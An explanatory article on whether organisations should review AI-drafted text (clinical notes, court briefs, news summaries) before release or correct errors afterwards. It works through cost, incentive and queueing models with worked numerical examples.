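# Checking AI Output Before Release or Correcting It Afterwards

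## What the two designs are and where they are used

Organisations use AI systems to draft medical notes, court filings, news summaries and other text, and some of the drafts contain mistakes. An organisation can hold each draft until a person or an automated system has checked it, or release it and correct errors as people find them. Checking first delays every draft, including the good ones, while correcting afterwards means that some people will rely on text that is wrong.

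The choice comes up often because AI drafting has spread quickly. In a survey of 598 British general practitioners, 40% said they were using AI tools to write up consultations, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Norway's biggest paper, VG, publishes about 200 articles a day, and an AI system proposes headlines and search terms for all of them, according to Trattner's *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (2026).

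### One draft, two designs

In March 2025, Bloomberg News correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but an AI-generated bullet-point summary in the article gave the wrong timing for a broader round of tariffs. Roush (2025) relays the case from The New York Times in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*.

An *output pipeline* is the series of steps from an AI system's draft to the text that someone reads or relies on. *Release* is the point in the pipeline when the draft takes effect. The tariff summary was released when the bullet points appeared on Bloomberg's site.

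If an editor had needed to approve the summary first, that approval would have been a *gate*, a check that a draft must pass before release. The editor would have compared the bullet points with the article and with what the newsroom knew about the tariff timetable, and might have noticed the mistake. But the summary was released with the mistake still in it, which makes the mistake an *escaped error*. Bloomberg then had to rely on *post-hoc correction*, which means finding and repairing an error after release by amending the text, adding a correction notice, or withdrawing or retracting the text.

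A gate can also fail by stopping or delaying a sound draft, which is a *false block*. In an invented example, a gate checks 1,000 summaries, 100 of which contain one error each. Its *detection rate*, the share of the errors present that a check finds, is 80%, so it finds 80 errors and misses 20. It also stops 5% of the 900 sound summaries, or 45. In total it stops 125 drafts, or one in eight, and more than a third of those were sound.

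Someone who knew only the "one in eight" could not work out the other figures, and many reports from working pipelines have this problem. At VG and the other newsrooms that share its system, a second AI model checks the first model's suggestions before a journalist sees them. Trattner writes that the second model rejected about one in six in October 2026. That rate could mean that it caught many bad suggestions or that it threw out many good ones.

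A gate can also stay in place while its detection rate falls to nearly zero. *Rubber-stamping* is approving a draft without a check that could have found its errors. Medical Economics reports that roughly 70% of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) use an AI tool for their notes, and that no technical mechanism confirms that a physician has read a note before signing it. Robert Wachter, chair of UCSF's department of medicine, doubts that a doctor who has just seen 49 perfect notes will read the fiftieth with full attention.

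Correction after release also has a detection rate, but it is harder to measure because a list of corrections doesn't include errors that no reader noticed.

### Where release falls in a clinic, a court and a newsroom

An *ambient scribe* is an AI tool that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing* gives the usual order of steps. The patient consents, the tool records or transcribes the conversation, and the AI system writes up the history, the examination and the medical reasoning. The clinician then reviews and edits the draft and attests to the final note. The note is released when the clinician signs it. Until then, official guidance treats the text as a draft, which the clinician edits more than writes. Cleveland Clinic's *Less Typing, More Talking* reports that more than 4,000 clinicians there were using a scribe within 15 weeks of its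 introduction, and that physicians must approve AI text before it enters the record. *Best Practices for Ambient Listening* (2025), from the American medical informatics association AMIA, recommends the same order.

Once the clinician has signed the note, the people best placed to notice a mistake are colleagues who use the record, the same clinician at a later visit, and the patient. British patients have a legal right to ask for inaccurate data about them to be corrected. A clinic can amend its own note fairly easily, but the text may already have been copied into letters and other records, and NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells organisations to correct those as well. The same guidance lets a clinic delete the recording and transcript after sign-off, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. If the clinic deletes them, someone who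 doubts the note a month later has little except memory to compare it with.

A brief in an American federal court is released when it is filed. Under the rule reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, at least one attorney of record must sign every paper. Under Tennessee's counterpart, in Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief without looking up its cases has skipped the checking that the signature is meant to ensure.

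After a lawyer files a brief, the other side and the judge read it and may look up the cases it cites. They sometimes find a *hallucination*, content that an AI system made up, such as a court case that does not exist. In Delaware, the court discovered invented authorities in a brief. The local counsel, one of three lawyers involved, took responsibility, though he said he had received the filing at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. In New York, other lawyers found the false citations, and the judge ordered the attorney who had filed them to pay those lawyers nearly $39,000, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.

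A lawyer can withdraw a brief after filing it, within limits. Under a federal rule reprinted by EDRM, an electronic-discovery organisation, an opponent who wants the court to impose a penalty must first serve the motion on the lawyer, and may not file it if the lawyer withdraws or properly corrects the brief within 21 days. Judge Grant, of a federal appeals court, described this as a reward for litigants who admit their mistakes. The waiting period applies to opponents, but not to a judge who finds the invented case first. Withdrawing the brief also does not give the other side back the hours it spent searching for that case.

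In a newsroom, release means publication, and either a person or a program can trigger it. At the Norwegian daily Bergens Tidende, an AI system writes a short version of each finished story, the reporter who wrote the story checks it, and an editor then checks it again. During the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024, Politico published AI-written "Live Summaries" on its homepage without human editing and outside its normal content system. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a statement from the union side of the dispute, reports that an arbitrator found that the summaries contained factual errors and that Politico did not correct them. If that account is right, the pipeline had no check before publication and no working way to correct errors afterwards. Politico's management said it respected the decision,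 in a statement printed in full in Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (2025). NABET-CWA's *Journalists Shut Down AI Slop at POLITICO* reports that the company will not revive the feature.

Many people can spot a mistake in a published news summary, including its readers, the people it names, and the reporter whose article it misstates. An editor can change or delete a web page in a moment, so a news summary is easier to correct or withdraw than a signed note or a filed brief. Most readers who have already closed the page will not see the change.

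### Four choices that people run together

The policy "A human checks everything before we publish" specifies when the check happens, who does it and how many drafts it covers, but not what happens to a draft that fails. An organisation can decide each of these separately.

Timing and the choice of checker are the easiest to confuse, because people often take "checked before release" to mean "checked by a person". At Redazione Zero, an Italian news site, AI agents gather the news and write the stories, and separate AI verifiers check the articles and block publication if they detect a problem. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, told Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, that he sets the rules but does not review or approve stories. He also keeps crime reporting, court reporting and medical advice off the site. RuntimeWire, an American outlet in the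 same article, falls between human and automated checking. Its founder, Ryan Merket, decides which kinds of story the system may publish automatically, and the system holds a story when the evidence is thin or when it cannot attribute a central fact.

Other publishers have software check the output before a person does. The European publisher Mediahuis is testing a chain of AI agents that draft routine news, check the facts and do a legal review before a human editor makes the final decision, according to Aspen Digital. The choice of human checker also matters, because someone who did not write the original story would first have to find out what was correct. Jan Stian Vold, an editor at Bergens Tidende, estimated for Trattner that reporters need between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the AI version of their own story, compared with three to five minutes to write a short version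 by hand. Vold's figures are guesses, and Trattner discloses that the newspaper helps to fund his research centre.

Coverage is the share of drafts, or the share of each draft, that gets a check. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) offers a scale for labelling it:

| Level | Review the text received |
|---|---|
| E0 | None |
| E1 | Automated tools only |
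| E2 | A person reviewed selected parts or aspects |
| E3 | A person reviewed the whole segment |
| E4 | Structured validation, for example by several people or a domain expert |

The proposal sensibly separates this scale from the question of who wrote the text, because a person's writing can go unchecked and an AI system's can get a careful review. But the scale combines the kind of checker with the amount of checking, so it has no obvious place for a pipeline in which software checks every sentence and a person reads one draft in twenty.

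Systems differ in how they handle a draft that fails the check. A clinician who finds a mistake in a scribe's note corrects it and signs, while RuntimeWire holds back a story that fails. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026) uses a third option, which is to fall back on an earlier text. A language model repairs text that scanning software has misread, and a small second model checks the changes block by block. If the second model vetoes a block, the system restores the original scanned text, so everything in the output comes from either the scan or the rewrite.

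The harm from a false block depends heavily on this last choice. In the scanning case, a false block rejects a good correction and leaves the old misreading in place. A newspaper that wrongly drops a summary still has the article. A clinic has no such fallback because the visit needs a note, so a clinician who rejects the draft has to write one.

### Most pipelines use both designs

Few organisations rely on a gate or on correction alone. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, clinicians should review and approve a scribe's output before anyone acts on it, and the organisation should then continually audit its notes and review incident reports. Federal courts combine the lawyer's signature with the 21-day chance to withdraw. Bloomberg said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2025) that its journalists could remove an AI summary both before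 and after publication. Bloomberg staff disputed this and said that they could not stop the tool from publishing errors, according to Darcy (2025) in *Bloomberg and the Bots*.

Editors have to divide their time between checking drafts and looking through published text, and reading more drafts does not always mean finding more errors. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* reports that the Indian news site Scroll has limited how much AI-assisted output its staff must review, because the close reading was tiring them. Some faults are also visible only across many texts. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gives the example of a translation tool that is biased towards male pronouns, which an editor could detect in 10,000 texts but not in one. Checking drafts one by one would miss this bias, so somebody also has to examine the output in bulk.

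Several kinds of evidence bear on how to divide effort between checking and correcting. A mathematical model can show which design costs less for given error rates, costs and delays, but someone has to supply those numbers. Experiments in which researchers plant known errors can measure a detection rate directly, but the reviewers are usually not doing their ordinary job. Records from clinics, courts and newsrooms come from ordinary work but contain only the errors that someone found. Surveys collect what reviewers believe about their own checking. Rules show what an organisation requires of its staff, which may differ from what the staff do. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* reports that newsroom AI policies widely call for human verification, but few specify how to carry it out.

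## Models of error cost: when checking before release pays

An organisation can compare a gate with post-hoc correction by working out what each costs per draft. A simple version needs six numbers, with all costs in minutes of somebody's time:

- q is the chance that a draft contains an error.
- s is the detection rate of the check.
- v is the time that one check takes.
- d is the cost of the delay, including any wait in a reviewer's queue.
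- r is the cost of repairing an error before release.
- L is the expected cost of an escaped error, including harm to people who relied on the text.

### The break-even rule

If the organisation releases every draft unchecked, a sound draft costs nothing further and a draft with an error costs L, so the average is qL. A gate costs v + d on every draft, sound or not. When a draft has an error, the reviewer either finds it, with probability s, and spends r on the repair, or misses it, and the organisation pays L after all. The average cost of the gate is therefore

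v + d + q[s·r + (1 − s)·L]

and the gate is the cheaper design when

v + d < q·s·(L − r)

The right-hand side is the most that a check can be worth. Errors that the reviewer misses cost the same under either design, so their costs cancel out.

Suppose that reviewers find half of the errors. If 5% of drafts contain an error, and finding it before release saves 600 minutes of later work, a check saves time on average if it takes less than 0.05 × 0.5 × 600 = 15 minutes. If only 1% of drafts contain an error and early repair saves 60 minutes, the limit is 18 seconds. These figures are invented, but the limit is probably closer to 15 minutes for a law firm that may have to withdraw a brief and pay the other side, and closer to 18 seconds for a newspaper that can amend a summary quickly. The editor at Bergens Tidende guessed that reporters take between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check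 an AI version of their own story. With a limit of 18 seconds, only the shortest of those checks would save time.

Organisations rarely know L, but they can calculate how large it must be for a check to be worthwhile. A two-minute check that finds half of the errors, on drafts that are wrong 1% of the time, is worthwhile only if an escaped error takes at least 400 minutes more to deal with than an early repair. An editor may be able to judge whether that is plausible without estimating L. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends the same calculation for judging AI tools in general. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worthwhile only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

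If the gate wrongly stops a share f of the sound drafts, and each one takes b minutes to sort out, these false blocks add an average of (1 − q)·f·b minutes per draft. With 5% of sound drafts stopped and 10 minutes lost on each, that is about half a minute per draft. This hardly matters when a check saves 15 minutes, but when it saves 18 seconds, the false blocks take more time than the gate can save, even if software does the checking at no cost.

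L itself is an average over two kinds of escaped error. Let g be the share that somebody later finds and corrects, C the cost of one of those, and U the cost of an error that nobody ever finds. Then

L = g·C + (1 − g)·U

Suppose that an escaped error causes a loss of 120 minutes if it is corrected and 1,000 minutes if it stays in the text, with q = 5%, s = 0.5 and r = 10. If people eventually find half of the escaped errors, L is 560 minutes and a check is worth almost 14 minutes. If they find 90%, L falls to 208 minutes and a check is worth about 5 minutes. So an organisation that gets better at correction has less reason to check beforehand.

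How the organisation estimates L also matters. A log of corrections leaves out hidden errors, so an editor who averages the losses recorded in it will get 120 minutes. On that figure, a check would seem worth less than 3 minutes, about a fifth of its real value when half of the errors stay hidden.

The rule can also overvalue checking before release, because it treats all errors as equally easy to find. If reviewers mostly notice misspelt names, which readers would have reported within the hour, and mostly miss subtle misstatements, the errors they find are the less costly ones. The L in the formula should be the average cost of the errors that the check finds, which may be well below the average for all errors.

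### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories faced this choice long before AI. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes a rule from the American statistician W. Edwards Deming for deciding whether to inspect parts from a supplier. Let p be the average fraction of parts that are defective, k1 the cost of inspecting one part, and k2 the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part. Under Deming's rule, the factory should inspect nothing if p is below k1/k2 and every part if p is above it.

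This is the break-even rule with perfect detection and no delay. Each inspection costs k1 and saves p × k2 on average. These amounts are the same for every part, so inspecting only half of the parts is never the cheapest policy.

In Deming's example of a television maker, a test cost $0.30 per circuit and a repair cost $30, so the threshold for testing was a 1% defect rate. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, yet the company tested them all. Each set had 60 circuits, so the unnecessary tests cost the company nearly $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the threshold was 0.05%. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, so the store's least expensive option was to check them all.

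The rule rests on four assumptions. The factory is considering one kind of part. It tests the finished product before shipping it. The product fails that test if and only if the part is defective. The factory has spare parts to replace the defective ones.

The assumptions about the final test do not hold for AI-drafted text. A television with a bad circuit fails on the factory bench, where the repair cost is known, but a note with a wrong dose in it looks like any other note. The person harmed by an error in text is often the one who discovers it, if anyone does. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, thought that nobody could put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness over a defective item or the business lost because of it, so he would probably have distrusted any precise figure for L.

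Deming also required the supplier's process to be in *statistical control*, which means that defects occur at random around a stable average. Otherwise, a value of p estimated from last month's parts may be wrong for next month's. This condition is hard for an AI drafting tool to meet, because a new model version or an unfamiliar type of document can suddenly change the error rate. Even when Deming's rule calls for no inspection, the buyer still has to inspect enough parts to know that the process has not changed.

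Estimating the error rate gets harder as errors get rarer. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, Deming describes a process with one defect in 5,000 parts. An inspector would have to examine 80,000 parts to find about 16 defects, and the resulting estimate would still have a standard error of 25%. The process might also have changed between the first part and the last. Deming adds that inspection misses some defects, especially when they are rare.

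The same book shows how small error rates add up. A car boot has 70 welded joints. If one weld in 2,100 fails, which Deming regards as very good work, about one boot in 30 leaks. Likewise, the q in the break-even rule applies to the whole draft. If a brief has 30 citations and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong.

### How long to check: Lijo's model

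The inspector in Deming's model either tests a part or does not, but a person reviewing a draft can also read for longer, and will usually find more errors. In October 2026, Lijo, an independent researcher, published a model in which the reviewer chooses how long to check.

The model starts from search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the time it takes to find it is random, with an average of κ (kappa) minutes. The chance of having found the error after V minutes is

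s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ = 5, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error within five minutes and an 86% chance within ten. The curve fits someone who searches steadily without knowing where the error might be.

Finding an error costs R minutes of repair, and missing it costs c minutes later on. The reviewer chooses V to make the expected total as small as possible:

V + q[s(V)·R + (1 − s(V))·c]

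This is the cost of the gate from the break-even rule, with no delay and a detection rate that depends on the time spent.

At the start of a check, a minute of reading has a chance of roughly 1/κ of finding an error that is there, and finding one saves c − R minutes. That minute is worth q(c − R)/κ on average, which is more than the minute it costs only if q is above

q† = κ/(c − R)

If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, this threshold is 0.85%. When the AI system's error rate is lower than that, checking costs more than it saves. When the error rate is higher, the reviewer should start checking, but each further minute is worth less than the one before, because an error would probably have turned up by now. The best time to stop is after κ·ln(q/q†) minutes. With the same numbers, the formula gives these results:

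| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | none | 5 |

The last column shows that readers get the same number of errors in the 1% row as in the top row, even though the AI system is twenty times more accurate. This is because the reviewer keeps reading until the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered error has dropped to 0.85%. A more accurate system's draft starts closer to that threshold, so the reviewer reaches it sooner, and the improvement only saves time. The released text becomes more accurate only when the system's error rate falls below the threshold and the reviewer stops checking altogether.

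Easier checking improves the text. If the tool links each claim to its source and κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold and the number of escaped errors both halve. At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time also drops from 12.3 minutes to 7.9.

#### Trusting the system too much

All of this assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. Lijo also works out what happens when the reviewer believes that it is m times lower than it really is. If both the mistaken reviewer and a well-informed one would still do some checking, the mistake multiplies the escaped errors by m and raises the total cost by

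κ(m − 1 − ln m)

With κ = 5, a reviewer who thinks the system is ten times better than it is saves about 12 minutes of reviewing time per draft, but the extra errors that escape turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes for the organisation. A manager who measures only reviewing speed would consider that reviewer more productive.

Trusting the system too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. A reviewer who thinks the system is ten times worse than it is spends about 7 minutes per draft on unnecessary checking. This is a reason to assume a high error rate when the true rate is uncertain.

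#### Earning the right to stop

An organisation can stop checking when q is below q†, but it first needs evidence that q is that low. Lijo applies the standard statistical rule that, if the true error rate were exactly q†, the chance of finding no errors would fall to 5% after about 3/q† drafts. For the 0.85% threshold, the organisation would need 352 audited drafts of the same kind without an error. If an escaped error loses 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the requirement rises to about 3,600 drafts.

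The calculation assumes that the auditors find every error. If they find only half, the organisation needs roughly twice as many clean audits, because half of the bad drafts would look clean. If the supplier replaces the model after draft 200, the audits no longer all describe the same process, which is Deming's problem with the 80,000 parts.

#### What depends on the shape of the search

The checking-time formulas and the constant number of escaped errors both depend on the exponential curve. Lijo tried two alternatives from the Weibull family, one in which the rate of finding an error falls as the search goes on and one in which it rises. In both cases the logarithmic formula failed, and the number of escaped errors changed with the AI system's error rate.

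The threshold for checking also depends on how soon a reviewer starts finding errors. If obvious errors turn up at once and the rest are hard to find, the first few seconds of reading are so productive that a quick look is worthwhile however rare errors are. But if the reviewer has to understand the document before finding anything, a quick look is nearly useless, and the sensible choices are a long check or none.

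The model also assumes that the reviewer sets a reading time and keeps reading after finding a problem. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error, slightly fewer errors escape when the AI system is worse. Errors escape in 0.60% of drafts when the error rate is 30%, and in 0.84% when it is 2%.

Some checks can also be completed. A lawyer can look up all 30 citations in a brief, after which no invented cases are left to find. In Lijo's own experiment with AI reviewers, nine look-ups covered every figure in a document, and no planted error got past a full check. The constant number of escaped errors is more believable for open-ended searches, such as looking for what a clinical note has left out.

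The result about trust holds up better. Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, a reviewer who believes errors are rarer will check no longer than before and let through at least as many errors. The figure of 33.5 minutes, however, depends on the exponential curve. The model also leaves out false blocks and allows only one important error per draft. Lijo does not measure c, so an organisation has to supply its own value, and c is the input it is least likely to have.

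### When the reviewer does not pay for the error

Lijo's model assumes that the reviewer counts the full loss from an escaped error, whoever bears it, but real reviewers may count only their own share. If an escaped error loses 600 minutes in total and only 60 of them are the reviewer's, then with κ = 5 and R = 10 the reviewer's threshold is 5/50, or 10%. A reviewer who counts only those 60 minutes will stop checking once the AI system is right 90% of the time, although the organisation wants checks to continue until it is right more than 99% of the time.

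*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict between a worker and their institution. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system and not check. The worker weighs their effort against their own reward for success and loss from failure. The institution has more at stake in the outcome and bears only part of the worker's effort.

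In this model, for a given amount of checking, the benefit of handing tasks to AI is proportional to the share handed over. A worker therefore does best to hand over all of them or none, much as Deming's factory inspects everything or nothing. A small change in the worker's skill at checking, or in the quality of the AI system, can move them abruptly from careful work by hand to handing everything over. The switch becomes gradual if relying heavily on AI carries a rising penalty of its own.

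A better AI system can make the work worse. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative values, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%, and success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution. Suppose the worker is bad at checking and would save 1 unit of effort by handing over the task. At 65%, the worker would lose 1.4 units from the system's lower success rate, so the worker does the task by hand. If the system improves to 70%, that loss falls to 0.7 units, so the worker hands over the task unchecked and is 0.3 units better off. The success rate drops from 75% to 70%, and the institution loses 1.3 units in failed tasks and gains only 0.3 from the saved effort.

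The worker in this example judges the system's quality correctly, but workers who overestimate it hand over even more. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also models a firm and a worker with different interests, and considers two remedies: making workers bear part of the cost of AI use, and correcting their beliefs about what the system can do.

Huang and colleagues show how to fit their model to data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts in 17 cases (44.7%) alone and 15 (39.5%) with AI help, while the system alone matched them in 14 (36.8%). From these figures they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the system's errors, but this estimate depends on a one-case difference between the clinician with AI help and the system alone. They present the exercise as an illustration, and it should not count as evidence of how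 often clinicians catch errors.

#### Paying people to stay alert

An organisation might try to close the gap by paying reviewers for accurate work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, found that this gets more expensive as the AI system improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

For example, a reviewer might earn a bonus whenever the released text is correct, and have the option of a two-minute check that finds half of the errors. If the AI system is wrong 5% of the time, checking raises the chance of the bonus by only 2.5 percentage points, so the bonus must equal at least 80 minutes' pay to justify the reviewer's two minutes. If the system is wrong 0.5% of the time, the bonus must equal at least 800 minutes' pay. The organisation also pays it on nearly every draft, because nearly every draft is correct even without a check.

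Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. When pay depends linearly on accuracy, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the system's error rate. More elaborate schemes may slow the growth, but no scheme based only on accuracy can stop it, including those that pay for results on a random sample of drafts or for agreement with other reviewers.

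Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Bastani and Cachon's view that a firm might rationally choose instead to limit or postpone its use of AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or use a less reliable system because people watch it more closely. The article also recommends systems that are predictably good at some tasks and bad at others. An organisation with such a system could estimate q in the break-even rule separately for each type of draft, and check only the types where checking pays.

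The proof by Yin and colleagues relies heavily on the assumption that a reviewer's pay cannot fall below zero. In the example, a penalty of 800 minutes' pay for each escaped error would also make the check worthwhile at an error rate of 0.5%. It would cost a diligent reviewer an average of only two minutes' pay per draft, which the organisation could add to the salary. But a diligent reviewer would still miss half of the errors and lose more than 13 hours' pay each time, which few employees would accept. Lawyers already face a similar risk when courts penalise them for invented citations.

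Yin and colleagues propose that the organisation make the AI system give a wrong answer in a small, random share of tasks and pay the reviewer a bonus for each planted error they correct. The reviewer's incentive then depends on how many errors the organisation plants, not on how many the system makes. If 5% of drafts contain a planted error, a bonus of 80 minutes' pay for each one found averages two minutes' pay per draft however good the system becomes, which makes the two-minute check worthwhile.

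Planted errors must look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the plants and skip the rest. Old, already corrected mistakes look natural, but an organisation with a very accurate system may not have many. Before release, an organisation that plants errors in live drafts must also remove every one that the reviewer misses.

### Prior rules and later liability

An outside body, such as a regulator or a court, may also have to decide whether to require a check before release or punish errors afterwards. The economist Steven Shavell studied this choice for accidents in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A rule that clinicians must approve AI notes before anyone uses them is a form of prior regulation, while making a lawyer pay for the trouble caused by an invented citation is a form of liability. Liability lets the firm decide whether to check its drafts, and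 a firm that expects to pay for the errors it releases has a reason to do so.

Shavell identifies four things that decide which approach works better, and each has a counterpart in AI-drafted text.

A newsroom knows which of its summaries tend to go wrong, and a regulator generally does not, which favours liability over mandatory checks. A regulator that required a five-minute check of every AI draft would waste time on drafts that warrant only 18 seconds of checking and require too little for drafts that warrant 15 minutes.

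Rules that apply before release have a stronger case when the responsible party cannot pay for the harm. A small clinic or a lawyer working alone may be unable to cover the damage from a serious error, and liability beyond what they can pay gives them no further reason to prevent one.

When the people harmed by an error don't sue, the firm that drafted the text bears much less than the full L. A patient may never learn that a wrong note led to the wrong treatment, and a thousand readers who each lost a little from a bad summary are unlikely to go to court. If early repair saves 600 minutes in total but only 60 of them for the firm, a check worth 15 minutes to everyone together is worth 1.5 minutes to the firm.

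A required check takes time on every draft, while liability costs money only when somebody brings a claim. Claims are expensive, so which approach costs less to run depends on how many there are.

In an earlier working paper of the same title, Shavell (1983) concluded that heavily regulated activities, especially those with significant risks to health or the environment, should face direct constraints. That reasoning applies better to clinical notes than to news summaries, because a wrong note can do serious harm that nobody traces back to it, while people misdescribed in a summary can often see the mistake and complain.

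In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) showed that neither liability nor safety regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators lack information and some of those who cause harm escape paying for it. Using both is generally better for society. American federal courts already combine them for briefs, through the lawyer's signature and the threat of a later penalty.

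## Models of delay: review queues and overloaded reviewers

The break-even rule treats the cost of delay as a fixed number, but a gate's delay depends on how busy its reviewers are. A reviewer who can check ten drafts an hour and receives five will reach most of them within minutes. If nine arrive each hour, the average draft waits almost an hour, even though the reviewer is idle for a tenth of the day.

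### Why waits grow near full capacity

A reviewer cannot use idle time to check drafts that have not arrived yet. If no drafts arrive before eleven and eight arrive at eleven, the quiet morning does not shorten the wait. A reviewer with less spare time takes longer to clear a backlog like this, and more new drafts join the queue in the meantime.

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the 1930s, gives the average wait. It applies when one reviewer takes drafts in order and the drafts arrive at random, independently of one another. The mean wait is

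W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × τ

- W is the mean time that a draft waits before its review starts.
- τ (tau) is the mean length of a review.
- ρ (rho) is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. It equals λτ, where λ (lambda) is the average number of drafts that arrive per unit of time, and it must be below 1.
- c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean, so it is 0 if every review takes equally long.

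Suppose review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 6 minutes, so most reviews are shorter than average, a few are much longer, and c is 1. At 8 drafts an hour, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and the mean wait is 0.8/0.2 × 6 = 24 minutes. The last column of the table gives the wait if every review took exactly 6 minutes.

| Drafts per hour | Reviewer busy | Mean wait | Mean wait with equal reviews |
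|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 114 minutes | 57 minutes |

At 10 drafts an hour or more, the queue never settles and waits keep growing.

More careful reading lengthens the wait, just as more drafts do. If the reviewer who receives 8 drafts an hour takes an average of 7 minutes per draft instead of 6, the mean wait rises from 24 minutes to 98. Managers who ask for more careful reading may not expect so large an increase.

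A waiting draft doesn't occupy anybody, so a minute of waiting usually matters less than a minute of work. If an hour's wait is as bad as 10 minutes of extra work, the gate in the example adds the equivalent of 10 minutes of work per draft at 8 drafts an hour, 15 minutes at 9 and 25 minutes at 9.5. A check worth 15 minutes of work per draft would therefore be a net gain at 8 drafts an hour, break even at 9 and be a net loss at 9.5.

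The formula can understate or overstate real waits. Drafts often arrive in bursts, such as before a court deadline or on election night, and bursts make waits longer. A standard approximation by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman replaces the 1 in (1 + c²) with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. If that measure is 3, the waits in the third column roughly double. But sharing a queue shortens waits. If two reviewers share one queue of 18 drafts an hour, each draft waits about 26 minutes on average, compared with 54 if each reviewer has a separate queue of 9. The averages also apply to a queue that runs without a break. At 9.5 drafts an hour, waits would take days to build up to the 114-minute average, so a desk that clears its backlog every evening will have shorter waits.

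### Corrections join the same queue

Releasing drafts unchecked removes the review queue, but somebody then has to correct the errors, often the person who would have checked the drafts. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error, readers eventually report all of them, and a correction takes an hour on average. At 8 drafts an hour, corrections keep the editor busy 40% of the time, half as much as the gate did. But if correction times also vary exponentially, a reported error waits an average of 40 minutes before the editor starts on it, because each job ahead of it is long. Sound drafts go out without delay, while faulty ones stay public for those 40 minutes and the hour the correction takes.

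Some errors still need correcting after the gate, because reviewers miss them. If reviewers find half the errors, one draft in forty still comes back for an hour's work, which adds 1.5 minutes to the average draft. Each draft then takes 7.5 minutes of the reviewer's time, so 8 drafts an hour take up all of it. The 24-minute wait in the table is correct only if the reviewer never has to handle escaped errors. At 7 drafts an hour, the mean wait is 14 minutes without corrections and just over two hours with them.

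In this example, a six-minute check saves the team 1.5 minutes of correction, so checking adds to the team's workload and can be justified only by the harm it prevents to readers. Checking would reduce the workload only if a correction took more than four hours, which is plausible for a withdrawn brief but not for a news summary.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, build this returning work into a model of AI-assisted teams. In their model, an AI system drafts at almost no cost in human time. A person reviews the draft, and if an error escapes, the same team spends further time on rework. The team's time per task is therefore

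review time + M × rework time

where M is 1 if an error escapes and comes back, and 0 otherwise. Longer review finds more errors, as in Lijo's model, but some may be impossible to find at all.

An organisation that measures only review time will count most tasks as quick successes. If a complaints department or customers deal with the errors, the drafting team may never record the rework, and AI will seem to save more time than it does.

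### When AI saves time but lengthens the queue

When tasks occasionally come back for hours of rework, the team's workload becomes less predictable, which raises c in the queue formula. Bartolucci and Vivo use this to show that AI can reduce the average time per task and still make tasks wait longer, an effect they call the variance wedge.

Let τ₀ and c₀ describe the time per task when people do the work by hand, and τ₁ and c₁ the time with AI, including rework. If the team is a single server, AI shortens the mean wait only when

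(1 + c₁²)/(1 + c₀²) < (τ₀/τ₁)² × (1 − λτ₁)/(1 − λτ₀)

The left side measures how much less predictable the work has become. The right side is how much extra unpredictability the queue can absorb, and it grows when AI saves more time per task or when the team was close to overload without AI.

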